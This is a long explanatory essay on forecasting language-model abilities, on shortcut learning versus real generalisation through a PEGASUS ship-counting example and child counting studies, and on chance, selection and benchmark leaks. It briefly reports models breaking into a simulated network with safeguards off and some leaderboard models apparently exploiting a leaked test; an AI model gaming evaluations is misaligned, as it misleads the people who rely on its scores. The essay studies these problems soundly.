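Here C is the logarithm of the training computation, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. F is the score of a model that has not yet begun to improve, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the curve, and a, b and c are constants. Hints and extra computation both move a model along the same curve, so models that fail without hints can still be used to estimate its shape. Setting H to zero removes the hints and gives the forecast for a larger model on the ordinary test.

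With the stronger model as the helper, a formula fitted to models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations predicted how a model trained with 10²³ would score on school mathematics problems, to within 3 percentage points of the true 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and adding models with up to 10²² operations hardly improved it. With the first two kinds of hint, the forecast from two small Qwen models was 3 points off for a version with 32 billion parameters, which scored 12%. The ordinary curve predicted nearly 100%. Across all the models and tests in the study, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

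A thousandfold lead is far longer than any that Snell and colleagues achieved, but the larger models already existed, so these were not strictly forecasts. The method needs worked solutions, and the version with the longest lead also needs a suitable stronger model. Differences between random seeds also mattered a lot. Using only the original training run at each size raised the average error of the forecasts made with the stronger model from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

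### Many public models and rare successes

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, trained no new models. They collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on standard tests and found that three combined scores accounted for about 97% of the variation. One of the three, roughly a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% by itself. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that relates these three combined scores to the score on a new task.

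Combining model families gives more points for fitting a curve, since a single family often has only three to five sizes. Ruan and colleagues generally fitted their curves to the 47 weaker models and tested them on the 30 stronger ones. The curves predicted performance well on tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, such as unscrambling words, and had smaller errors than curves based on training computation. The researchers published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, some of which had not existed in May. The forecasts were still accurate, including for a model with 405 billion parameters.

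However, placing a new model on the curve requires its scores on the standard tests. The method can save a developer from running a difficult test, but it cannot forecast how a model that has not yet been trained will perform unless the developer first forecasts those scores. This may be possible, because scores within a model family rise fairly steadily with the logarithm of computation, but it adds a second source of error.

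Better measurement can also reveal progress where ordinary tests record only zeros. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) have a model attempt a problem repeatedly until it has succeeded once or twice. If the second success comes on attempt 20,000, the estimated pass rate is 2/20,000, or one in 10,000. Researchers can use such low pass rates to fit a curve long before the ability is useful.

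After only two successes, the estimate for a single problem is typically off by about 70% of the true rate, so the method depends on averaging over many problems. Rarer successes require more attempts, and van Adrichem and colleagues note that the number needed can become prohibitive. The method is also unsuitable for multiple-choice questions, because random guessing soon produces a correct answer.

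According to Berti and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (2024) predict later success on a hard task from scores on simpler tasks that correlate with it. They found emergent abilities harder to predict than others but not entirely unpredictable.

### Warning signs inside a network

A forecast can also predict when an ability will appear during training, rather than at what size. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to do this by monitoring the network's internal activity. The ability was continuing a repeated sequence, which depends on induction heads. An induction head needs another head that attends to the previous token, so Howe used the appearance of that other head as a sign that the ability was coming.

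Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seed. They learned to continue sequences after 5,650 to 7,400 steps, and the warning came a median of 975 steps earlier, a lead of about 15% of the training run. A rule based on the loss ranked the runs equally well, but its lead was only 50 steps, so it detected the change as it was happening. Howe used half the runs to set a 300-step forecast window, and the ability appeared within it in all 15 of the others. The forecast was also right in all 10 new runs with a wider network and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language.

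In a language designed so that attending to the previous token was useful in itself, the warning appeared even in all ten networks that could not learn to continue sequences. Combining the internal signal with early signs of copying in the output removed these false alarms. The lead of 975 steps also did not stay fixed when Howe changed the learning rate, but across 80 runs the warning came fairly consistently at about 84% of the way to the ability.

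Howe worked alone, using two-layer networks and artificial languages, and studied a single ability whose precursor was already well known. Howe does not claim that the findings apply to the largest models. For most abilities, including counting items in an article, nobody knows what to monitor.

Every method described so far also requires someone to name the ability first. Ganguli and colleagues noted that people may not know a model has an ability until someone happens to give it the right input. Google's researchers could have fine-tuned small networks on lists of ships and forecast when a larger one would count them, but they apparently had no reason to test counting until a summary contained the word "four".

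### Averages over many abilities

Trends are steadier when they combine many tasks, because sudden gains on individual tasks happen at different model sizes and average out, as they do in the loss. Developers and governments therefore follow combined measures, which are of some use for judging general progress but little use for predicting which ability will appear next.

One such measure is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that the horizon, on mainly software tasks, is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. A model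 with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length, and the trend can't be used to predict which ones.

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. According to an Epoch AI analysis from September 2026, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On 11 November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record and higher than the trend predicted. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it later that month. Even a score that combines many tests can therefore depart from its trend, though scores on a single task can depart much further.

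*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published in December 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, describes a simulated company network that a model has to break into. GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI's previous generation of models, had never succeeded, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run that finished. The conditions were favourable, since the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start, but the change was still abrupt. Steady improvement on the separate steps of a break-in could produce such a change, but to forecast it, one would have to know how far each earlier model got before it failed.

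## What separates generalisation from surface pattern matching

Even a correct forecast of a network's score on a counting test would not show how the network gets its answers. The rule for counting is itself a pattern, although people who doubt that networks can count often say that they only match patterns. Each additional ship in a list raises the correct count by one. A network that learned this pattern from news articles has matched a pattern, and so has a child who learned to count from examples.

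*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a pattern is real if some description of it is shorter than a full list of the data and predicts better than chance. Counting and the rule that longer lists go with bigger numbers both meet this definition, which is why training can reward either.

The two rules differ in range, the set of inputs over which an ability holds. Finding the range means testing which changes to the input leave performance intact, and whether the answer depends on what makes it right or on something that merely accompanies it. "Four" is the right word because there are four frigates. The length of the list and the number of commas usually vary with the number of frigates, but they don't make the word right. Such features are surface cues, and a network that relies on one gives wrong answers when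 the cue no longer matches the number of frigates.

### Stars and moons

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the problem with a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from moons. The training pictures always had stars at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers put the shapes in other places, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were and not what they looked like.

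At least three rules fitted the training pictures. One could go by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the pictures indicated which rule the researchers had in mind. Geirhos and colleagues sort the possible rules by how far they work:

- Some fail even on the training examples, such as calling every picture with a white pixel a star.
- Some work on the training examples but fail on new examples of the same kind.
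- Shortcuts work on new examples of the same kind but fail when conditions change.
- The intended rule still works when conditions change.

A test set that developers split off at random, like the one in XSum, contains new examples of the same kind as the training data. It can reveal that a network has memorised its training articles, but a network that uses a shortcut passes as easily as one that has learned the intended rule.

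Networks also learn shortcuts in practical uses. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and was relying on each hospital's pneumonia rate. Animals can use shortcuts too. Rats in a maze seemed to distinguish subtle shades of colour despite their poor colour vision, but when experimenters controlled for smell, they found that the rats had been smelling the paint.

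People decide which rule is the intended one, as Geirhos and colleagues concede. If the task had been to sort pictures by position, the network would have found the right rule, and shape would have been the distraction. A cue is therefore "superficial" only relative to a task. This causes little trouble in the ship example, because a sentence about six frigates is either true or false of the article.

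### Five ways to arrive at "four"

A network could produce the word "four" for the original article in several ways. The table lists them roughly in order of how many articles they work for, from fewest to most.

| Method | How it produces "four" | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling this article | The network reproduces a sentence about these ships from its training data | On any edited list |
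| Matching similar articles | It uses the number from training articles with similar wording | On lists unlike those in training |
| Reading a cue | It converts the length of the list, or its commas, into a number | Where the cue and the number disagree |
| A limited procedure | It registers each ship once and keeps a tally | On lists above a certain size |
| A procedure without limit | It repeats the same step for every further ship | Only when memory or space for the input runs out |

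Remembering the frigate article could explain the model's original summary, but not the correct numbers it gave for the edited lists. It is harder to rule out that the model relied on similar articles in its training data, since news stories often list two, three or five names.

Surface cues are even harder to rule out, because Liu and Zhao changed them whenever they changed the number of ships. In their articles, a list of n ships has n − 2 commas and 2n + 1 words. A program that counted the commas and added two would have given the correct number for all five articles, including the one PEGASUS got wrong.

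The word "HMS" may also have been a cue, which could explain the error. Every version of the article ends by mentioning the aircraft carrier HMS Ark Royal, so "HMS" appears once more than there are frigates. With six frigates it appears seven times, and PEGASUS wrote "Seven". But PEGASUS did not always count "HMS", because it would then have answered "three" for two frigates and "five" for four. It may have included the carrier only in the longest list, but five summaries are too few to tell this from an ordinary miscount.

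The ladder combines two separate questions, what the network tracks and how many items it can count. A program that counts commas counts accurately but counts the wrong thing. Another might track ships correctly but miscount after five. A network could also use one method for short lists and another for long ones. To tell the methods apart, researchers need articles for which the methods give different answers, such as one that names the same ship twice.

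### What counting requires

Psychologists have a more exact account of counting, which they developed to study children. In 1978 Rochel Gelman and C. R. Gallistel listed five principles:

- **One-to-one correspondence:** each item gets one number word, and each word goes to one item.
- **Stable order:** the number words always come in the same order.
- **Cardinality:** the last word gives the number of items in the whole set.
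- **Abstraction:** the items can be of any kind.
- **Order irrelevance:** it makes no difference which item one starts with.

*Cognitive Development Is a Reconstruction Process that May Follow Different Pathways* describes one-to-one correspondence, stable order and cardinality as the most important counting principles. The number words need not be the usual ones. In *Re-visiting the competence/performance debate in the acquisition of the counting principles*, Le Corre, Van de Walle and colleagues (2006) report that Gelman and Gallistel observed children who always counted "one, three, four, six", and a few who used the alphabet.

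The principles are mostly about the steps of a count, while a summary contains only the result, but some of them still have consequences visible in that result. If a network applies one-to-one correspondence, naming a ship twice should not raise the count it reports. Shuffling the names should not change the count, and a list of hospitals should work as well as a list of frigates. Liu and Zhao only added and removed ships, so their articles tested none of these consequences.

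Reciting number words is much easier than counting. In 1990 the psychologist Karen Wynn asked young children, who could already recite a short list of number words, to hand over a specific number of objects from a bowl. Some gave one object when asked for "one" but an arbitrary larger number for any other word. Others gave the right number only for "one" and "two", or only for "one", "two" and "three". Le Corre and colleagues call all these children subset-knowers, because they know the exact meaning of only some of the words they recite.

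These children could count aloud without using the result. After counting objects, subset-knowers answered "how many?" with the last word of their count only about 20% of the time, compared with about 70% for children who understood the cardinal principle. When a count showed that they had handed over the wrong number, some changed the count instead of the objects, for example counting "1, 2, 5" when Wynn had asked for five.

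Adults don't always count either. The economist William Stanley Jevons found that he could judge the number of beans in a box without error up to four, but did worse as the number rose further, according to *Modulating Attentional Load Affects Numerosity Estimation*. Psychologists call this instant recognition of small numbers subitising. Reaction times change at about the same point. In *Aging and Visual Counting*, younger adults took about 52 milliseconds longer to respond for each additional dot up to three or so, and about 359 milliseconds longer for each one beyond that.

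Adults can usually recognise up to four objects at a glance, so a person can be right about two, three and four objects without counting. There is no reason to expect the same limit in a network that reads names in a text, but the comparison shows why success with small numbers is weak evidence for a counting procedure. Of the four numbers PEGASUS got right, only "five" is above the human limit.

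### Can a child who counts to five count?

Psychologists usually accept success with small numbers as evidence that a child has learned a general rule. In the version of Wynn's task in *Early number word learning*, a child gives toy cars to a puppet. The experimenter asks for one more car after each success and one fewer after each failure, up to a maximum of five. A child who hands over five cars correctly on at least two out of three requests gets credit for the cardinal principle, which applies to numbers of any size.

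If a child can count out five objects, that is good evidence that the child can also count out six or eight, provided the child knows the words. Wynn found that children learned "one", "two" and "three" separately, with four or five months between stages on average, but found no child who understood "four" without also understanding the other number words in their counting list.

PEGASUS was right about five ships and wrong about six. It had only one attempt at each number, so it did not quite meet the standard for children. A more serious problem is that the standard relies on children developing in such a way that those who can handle five items can usually handle more, and nobody has shown that this is true of networks. The same score can therefore be weaker evidence of a general ability in a network than in a child.

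The reason for a failure also matters. Suppose two children can each hand over five toy cars when asked, but not six. One counts correctly but knows number words only up to "five", so she can hand over six cars as soon as she learns that "six" comes next. The other learned the meaning of each number separately and has to learn "six" the same way. Their scores are equal, but only the first child has a procedure that extends to larger numbers.

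Something similar happens in adults who speak Tsimane', a language of the Bolivian Amazon. *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* describes a study by Pitt and colleagues in which some speakers could count only to about 20 and others to 40 or more. On harder matching tasks, people who couldn't count as high seemed to switch from exact answers to estimates when the quantities exceeded the highest number they could count to. A missing word cannot explain the error in PEGASUS, since "six" is common in news stories and the network answered with the next number word, "seven".

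Even children who pass the test may understand less than it suggests. Carey and Barner (2019), in *Ontogenetic Origins of Human Integer Representations*, cite evidence that some of these children at first follow a "blind procedure", which gives the right number without the child grasping why it works. They also describe an experiment in which 60 children who had recently passed were taught to pick which of two pictures showed ten animals. All the children learned the training pairs, but with new animals in new arrangements they did no better than guessing, choosing correctly 52% of the time when the other picture showed 20. The same child can therefore have one number skill that works on any set of toys and another that works only on the training pictures.

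### Competence and performance

A wrong answer does not prove that an ability is missing. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's knowledge (competence) from how the speaker uses it on a given occasion (performance). Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who knows the right form but says "I swimmed yesterday" by accident. Likewise, someone who gets lost in a long sentence full of nested clauses may know the grammar but have run out of working memory.

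Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines should allow for obstacles that keep a subject from showing what it knows, as comparisons between adults and infants already do. Babies drop their toys because their hands are clumsy, but they show that they know something about gravity by staring longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. Allowing for such obstacles can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers taught a chimpanzee called Nim sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

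The "Seven" in the summary could be a slip of this kind if the program chose the sentence containing it because of the other words. One could check by comparing the probabilities the network gives to "six" and "seven" in a fixed sentence about the frigates. If "six" were more probable, the fault would lie in how the program chose its sentence, but a higher probability for "seven" would rule out that explanation.

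Without such checks, a defender could explain away any failure as poor performance. Research on children shows how to avoid this. Gelman and others argued that Wynn's task was too demanding, because a child has to remember the number while assembling the objects. Gelman found that 60% of two-and-a-half-year-olds could count and name sets of up to five on an easier task, where they looked at a card and said what was on it. Le Corre and colleagues then gave each child both easy and hard tasks. With a few exceptions, children who failed the hard tasks also failed the easy ones, so task difficulty explained little.

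Critics can also be unfair to machines by judging them against an inflated idea of human competence, a bias that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation". A network that miscounts six ships does worse than an adult would, but one that miscounts 300 names has made a mistake that most people would also make without a pencil.

### Many rules for five results

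Suppose PEGASUS made no slip and its five answers came from a fixed rule. The rule could be "give the right number up to five, and one too many after that". Or it could be

answer = n + (n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5)/24

where n is the number of ships. For two to five ships one of the brackets is zero, so the answer is n. For six ships the fraction is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1/24 = 1, and the answer is seven. Both rules fit everything Liu and Zhao observed, but for seven ships one gives eight and the other twelve. Testing a seventh ship would eliminate at least one of them, and there would still be endless others that agree on every list anyone has tried and differ on the next.

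Nobody believes that PEGASUS computes that fraction, and the usual reply to this problem is that simpler rules are more likely. That is reasonable, but what counts as simple depends on the design of the network. In the experiment with stars and moons, position was also a simple rule, and the network learned it instead of shape, which people find more natural. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not have used position as a shortcut in that experiment. More varied tests and knowledge of the network's design can rule out some of the possible rules, but correct answers alone can never narrow them down to one.

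### A machine with all the answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) argues that no amount of correct behaviour is enough to show that a machine is intelligent. He imagines a machine built to hold a typed conversation for an hour. The number of conversations that people can type in an hour is huge but finite, so programmers list every one in which the machine's side makes sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on its list that begin that way, picks one and types its next line. It repeats this after each reply.

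Block's machine would respond sensibly to anything, but he thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of every clever remark in advance. If he is right, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

One objection is that nobody could build the machine. By a rough estimate in Block's paper, the list would contain 10^1500 conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine need only be logically possible, because his argument targets a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly. Another objection is that a person, unlike the machine, could in principle keep talking for more than an hour. Block answers that people also stop eventually, and that the programmers could prepare the machine for a conversation of any fixed length. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply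 to Block, accepts that the machine is unintelligent but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If that is right, behaviour could be enough to determine whether a system is intelligent.

For real networks, size matters more than it does in Block's argument. A table giving the answer for every ordered list of six different ships from a fleet of 100 would need 100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96 × 95 entries, or about 860 billion. That is about 1,500 entries for each of the 568 million parameters in PEGASUS, so a network of that size that answered correctly for all these lists could not be storing them one by one. But a table that converts the length of a list into a number needs only a handful of entries. Correct answers across a wide range of lists can therefore rule out stored articles without ruling out a cue such as length, which is one reason researchers also examine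 what happens inside networks.

### A sharp line or a matter of degree

The best argument for a sharp line between counting and its imitations is that some methods can't become counting however much they improve. Carey and Barner make this point about the approximate sense of number that people share with other animals. An estimate can become more and more precise, but it still lacks the step from one number to the next and the pairing of items with words that a counting procedure has. Someone who has that procedure can deal with a new size by repeating a step, while someone who has learned a separate answer for each size must learn another. Wynn found that children acquire the numbers from four upwards together, which suggests that they cross such a line.

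However, no person or machine can carry out a procedure without limit. We can say that a child could count for ever only if we ignore the limits of memory, attention and lifespan. Block, in a reply about conversation, points out that this assumes memory can be separated from the mechanism that uses it. That is possible in an ordinary computer program, because the instructions stay the same when the computer gets more memory. But a network's parameters may serve as both memory and mechanism, in which case it is unclear what "the same network with more memory" would be.

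Freeborn argues that understanding comes in degrees. Most systems fall somewhere between one that has only stored its examples and one with a compact internal model that predicts well under many conditions. Freeborn suggests that networks typically have "fractured understanding", made up of many pieces that each work locally instead of a few principles that work everywhere. A network that counts correctly to five in some articles and fails in others would fit this description.

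Results from image generators also suggest a gradual change from memorisation to generalisation. In *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, Pham (2026) trained generators on image collections of different sizes. Those trained on few images mostly reproduced them, and the share of new images rose steadily as the collections grew. At intermediate sizes, the same generator produced both copies and new images.

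The two views are partly about different things. Whether a network contains a step that it can repeat for each further item may well have a yes-or-no answer, but one can't determine it from a score. Tests measure range, which comes in degrees.

### Measuring memory and generalisation

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) measured the difference in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*. They used an artificial language simple enough that they could calculate the best possible score for a network that had learned only the language's grammar.

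Wang and colleagues' language has 60 words in six categories of ten, called A, B, C, D, E and U. Every sentence has one word from each of A to E, in that order, with a U word either before or after them. There are 100,000 possible sequences from A to E. The researchers used half of them for training and held back 5,000 for the test. Each training sequence occurs with all ten U words in both positions, which makes a million training sentences.

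They measured how many bits of information a sentence contains for the network:

I(x) = −log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the probability the network gives to sentence x. Fewer bits mean that the network finds the sentence more predictable, or, in the language of the paper, compresses it better. Two reference values follow from the design:

- A network that has learned nothing gives each of the 60 words the same probability at each of the six positions, so a sentence has 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits.
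- A network that has learned the grammar perfectly, but remembers no particular sentence, chooses between two positions for U and ten words in each category. A sentence then has 1 + 6 × log₂ 10 = 20.93 bits.

If familiar and held-out sentences both approach 20.93 bits, the network is learning the grammar. If familiar sentences fall below that value, the network must also have stored information about which sentences occurred in training, because knowing the grammar alone isn't enough to get a better score.

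Wang and colleagues trained transformers with one, two and four layers for a million steps. Early in training, predictions of familiar and held-out sentences improved together in all three, so the networks learned the grammar from the start. The smallest network stayed close to the limit. In the larger two, familiar sentences later fell below 20.93 bits while held-out sentences became less predictable again, especially in the four-layer network. By the end, the average held-out sentence was less predictable to the two-layer network than about 88% of the familiar ones, and for the four-layer network the figure was close to 100%. The figure would be 50% for a network that did not distinguish between familiar and held-out sentences.

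The researchers conclude that the boundary between generalisation and memorisation is gradual. They found that, in this language at least, generalisation came before memorisation, and they contrast this with a proposal by Morris and colleagues that language models memorise first and begin to generalise only when their capacity is full.

The held-out sentences are the most informative part of this measure. A network that memorised the million training sentences perfectly and gave every other sentence zero probability would need log₂ 1,000,000 = 19.93 bits for each training sentence. A network with perfect knowledge of the grammar would need only one bit more. But the memorising network's score on held-out sentences would be infinitely bad.

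The measure can distinguish learning a rule from storing sentences, but it can't show whether the rule is the intended one or a shortcut that works equally well throughout the language. This is because the held-out sentences have the same grammar and length as the training sentences, which makes them what Geirhos and colleagues would count as new examples of the same kind. The calculation also requires a language whose grammar the researchers wrote themselves, so nobody can work out how predictable a BBC sentence about four frigates would be to a network that had learned to count but remembered no particular article.

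## When a success is a fluke: chance, selection and leaked answers

How a network got an answer right matters only if it would get similar questions right again. It might not, for three common reasons: the network made a lucky guess, researchers picked out the answer because it was right, or the answer was in the training data. Researchers can address these problems, respectively, by running more independent trials, fixing the test in advance, and using questions whose answers cannot have been in the training data.

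### Three right answers out of four

The original summary with "four" gave Liu and Zhao the idea for the test, so it does not count as a test result. If its number had been wrong, they would have had nothing to follow up. That leaves four summaries, three of which have the right number.

Suppose the network knew only that a small number belonged in the sentence, and picked evenly among five number words. Its chance of being right would be 0.2 each time, and its chance of getting at least three out of four would be

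4 × 0.2³ × 0.8 + 0.2⁴ = 0.027

or 2.7%. That makes blind guessing an unlikely explanation, but few people would have proposed it anyway. A network that roughly estimates the number from the length of the list, and is right half the time, gets at least three out of four 31% of the time.

The 95% interval for the network's true accuracy runs from about 19% to 99%, calculated with a method that C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934. A network with a true accuracy of 19% would do this well or better only 2.5% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 99% would do this badly or worse only 2.5% of the time. The network might therefore get four in five such articles wrong, or almost none.

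A network with accuracy a gets n answers right in a row with probability aⁿ. At 95% accuracy, it gets 58 in a row 5.1% of the time and 59 in a row 4.8% of the time. To claim at least 95% accuracy with 95% confidence, a developer therefore needs 59 successes without a failure, or 93 trials if one of them fails.

| Right answers in a row | Lowest accuracy they support with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
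| 4 | 47% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

These calculations assume that the trials are independent, but all the ship summaries come from one article. Its plain list of names in the first sentence may make counting easy, in which case the network would do well on every version and badly elsewhere. Statisticians allow for this by replacing the number of trials n with

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

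where ρ is the correlation between results from the same article. If ρ is 0.5, four summaries are worth 1.6 independent ones, and 59 versions of the frigate article would be worth about two. Adding more ships to the list would therefore help far less than using other articles.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026), an experiment on leaked answers, collected 589,824 answers from language models. These came from only 2,048 families of tasks, so Singh counted each family as one observation when calculating the margins of error.

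### Examples that someone noticed

The frigate summary attracted attention because it was striking. XSum's test set has 11,334 articles. If a quarter of their summaries contain a plain number, as in XSum as a whole, that makes about 2,800. A network that produced a correct and surprising number in only 1% of these would still give its developers 28 examples to choose from. They would probably find a good one whether the network was usually right or usually wrong, so the example provides almost no information about how often it is right.

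The same problem affects the choice of which ability to test. Twenty teams might each notice something different in a network's output and check it with four trials. If the network is only guessing, with a one-in-five chance of being right on each trial, there is a 42% chance that at least one team gets three or more right answers. That team can publish its result, and readers may never hear about the others.

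Even the 2.7% assumes that Liu and Zhao had decided in advance to test four new versions, and they did not publish their plan. If they had instead decided to keep adding ships until the network made a mistake, the relevant figure would be the chance of at least three successes before the first failure, which is 0.2³, or 0.8%. The summary of the results would be the same under either plan. Liu and Zhao did publish the network's wrong answer, which many would have been tempted to leave out to give the network a perfect record.

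The remedy is to write down the articles, the numbers of ships, the program's settings and the scoring rule before the first run, then report every result. Researchers can also let a program choose their examples at random, as Zhang and colleagues did for the sample summaries in their PEGASUS paper. Singh chose the settings without using results from the main experiment, and every planned answer was completed.

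Singh also used Holm's procedure to correct for running four main tests. At the usual 5% threshold, the strongest result must have a probability of arising by chance below 1.25%, the next below 1.67%, the third below 2.5%, and the weakest no higher than 5%. All four results passed easily.

### Did PEGASUS already have the answer?

Zhang and colleagues checked whether leaked answers had raised PEGASUS's scores. They compared every test summary with every page in C4, the collection of web text used to pre-train one version of the network, and measured what share of the summary's pairs of neighbouring words also appeared on the page. For XSum, 15% to 20% of the test items overlapped heavily with some page. Removing these items changed the scores by no more than 1%. The researchers also read the items where every word pair in the human summary appeared on a web page, and found that the network's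 summaries were very different.

This is good evidence that memorisation does not explain PEGASUS's XSum score. A small effect is still possible, because if a fifth of the items had leaked and the leak had raised the score on each by 5%, removing them would lower the average by only about 1%.

The check settles much less about the frigates, because an average over thousands of articles hardly changes if the network remembers one of them. The check also covered only C4, not the 1.5 billion news and news-like articles that Google used for another version of PEGASUS. Those articles date from 2013 to 2019, and the frigate story is from early 2013. Liu and Zhao also don't say whether the story came from XSum's test set. Developers normally take their examples from the test set, but if this one came from the training articles, the network had already trained on the BBC's own sentence about a hundred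 times.

Most of the summary differs from that sentence, so the network did not repeat all of it, but it may have repeated the phrase "four Royal Navy frigates". Memory of that phrase cannot explain the numbers for the edited lists.

### Leaks in other words

Developers usually look for leaks by searching the training data for strings of words from the test. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, showed how much this can miss. They searched all the public fine-tuning data of Olmo 3 and 1% of its pre-training data for items that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. A program found the passages closest in meaning to each question, and a language model judged whether solving one was enough to solve the other.

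They found such duplicates for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a collection of competition programming problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Together, the standard filters removed 11% of the duplicates for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

The researchers then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems written as short stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86%, and it rose as much on the other half as on the reworded half. It did not rise on a related test, but the model did little better than guessing there, so that test might not have detected an improvement. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalisation.

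They repeated the experiment on three models with a more realistic mixture, in which each of the chosen questions had four reworded copies among 10,000 training examples. The models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the remaining questions than models trained without the copies. For Olmo 3, this difference was partly because the model trained without copies got worse.

This exposes a weakness in the check on PEGASUS. If a leak also helps with questions that did not leak, the score is still inflated after the leaked ones are removed. This also makes it harder to define a leak. After training on reworded MBPP exercises, Olmo 3 improved from 55% to 67% on a different set of programming problems, which looks more like learning to program than remembering answers.

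### Fresh questions

Another way to detect leaks is to write a new test that resembles the old one and compare the scores. Researchers at the company Scale AI did this for GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems. People wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*).

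The comparison is fair only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones from GSM8k. When shown four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, they solved an average of 4.4 new problems, compared with 4.1 old ones. Two language models that predate GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, and models that assigned a higher probability to the old problems tended to have larger drops. The leading models of the time showed almost no drop. Either their developers had removed leaked problems more carefully, or the models could solve such problems whether or not the problems were in their training data. The Scale AI researchers favoured the second explanation, because only the largest of Mistral's models showed no drop, and a company was unlikely to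 clean the data for just one of its models.

A model can score lower on new problems and still do more than recite memorised answers. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, lost 6% but solved more than half of the new problems. Small drops can also be due to chance, since a model with a true accuracy of 70% can easily score two percentage points higher or lower on 1,205 problems.

Several little-known models near the top of a public ranking did much worse on the new problems. The researchers concluded that many of these models were mainly exploiting the old test. Selection probably added to the drop, since a model at the top of a long list has often been lucky as well, and that luck does not carry over to new questions.

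According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), people soon copy new tests to code repositories, discussion forums and other collections, and the copies can end up in training data. The Scale AI researchers kept their problems private at first, but they had to send them to the companies that run commercial models in order to test those models.

### Looking for signs of memory

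Most developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders have to infer leaks from a model's behaviour. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried several methods on six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which newer ones have since overtaken. They used questions from the MMLU exam and obtained very different figures:

- A web search found 13.8% of 513 questions online together with their answers.
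- On 100 other questions, replacing names with indirect descriptions lowered average accuracy by 7 points.
- When the researchers hid a wrong option or a word of the question, the models restored enough of it for 72.5% of the questions to count as leaked.

The last figure is probably far too high, because the researchers compared the models with someone who picks a word at random from the whole vocabulary. A person who has never read a question can often work out a missing word from the rest of the sentence. The results for single subjects are also imprecise. The researchers call philosophy the most affected subject, with 67% of its questions found online, but that is six questions out of nine, and the 95% interval runs from 30% to 93%. They also calculated how much leaks raised the scores, rather than measuring it, by multiplying accuracy by the share of leaked questions and by 0.4.

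Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, examined the confusion between remembered and merely predictable text. A model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because the name is a common placeholder, not because it remembers a particular document. They therefore calculate

probability of the ending after its own beginning / average probability of the ending after other beginnings

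and count a passage as memorised only if the ending is probable and the ratio is high. In the largest models they tested, from the LLaMA and OPT families, 55% to 90% of the passages that an earlier method had labelled as memorised failed this test.

One way to test for memorisation is to change a question slightly and check whether the model suddenly fails. *Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, Barr and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to eight programming models and 19 test sets. Researchers had long suspected leaks in two of the sets, Defects4J and CVEFixes, but the models coped well with changes to both. On a scale where higher numbers mean more sudden failures, CVEFixes scored below 0.1 and Defects4J scored 0.2 to 0.4, while other program-repair tests scored 0.5 to 0.8.

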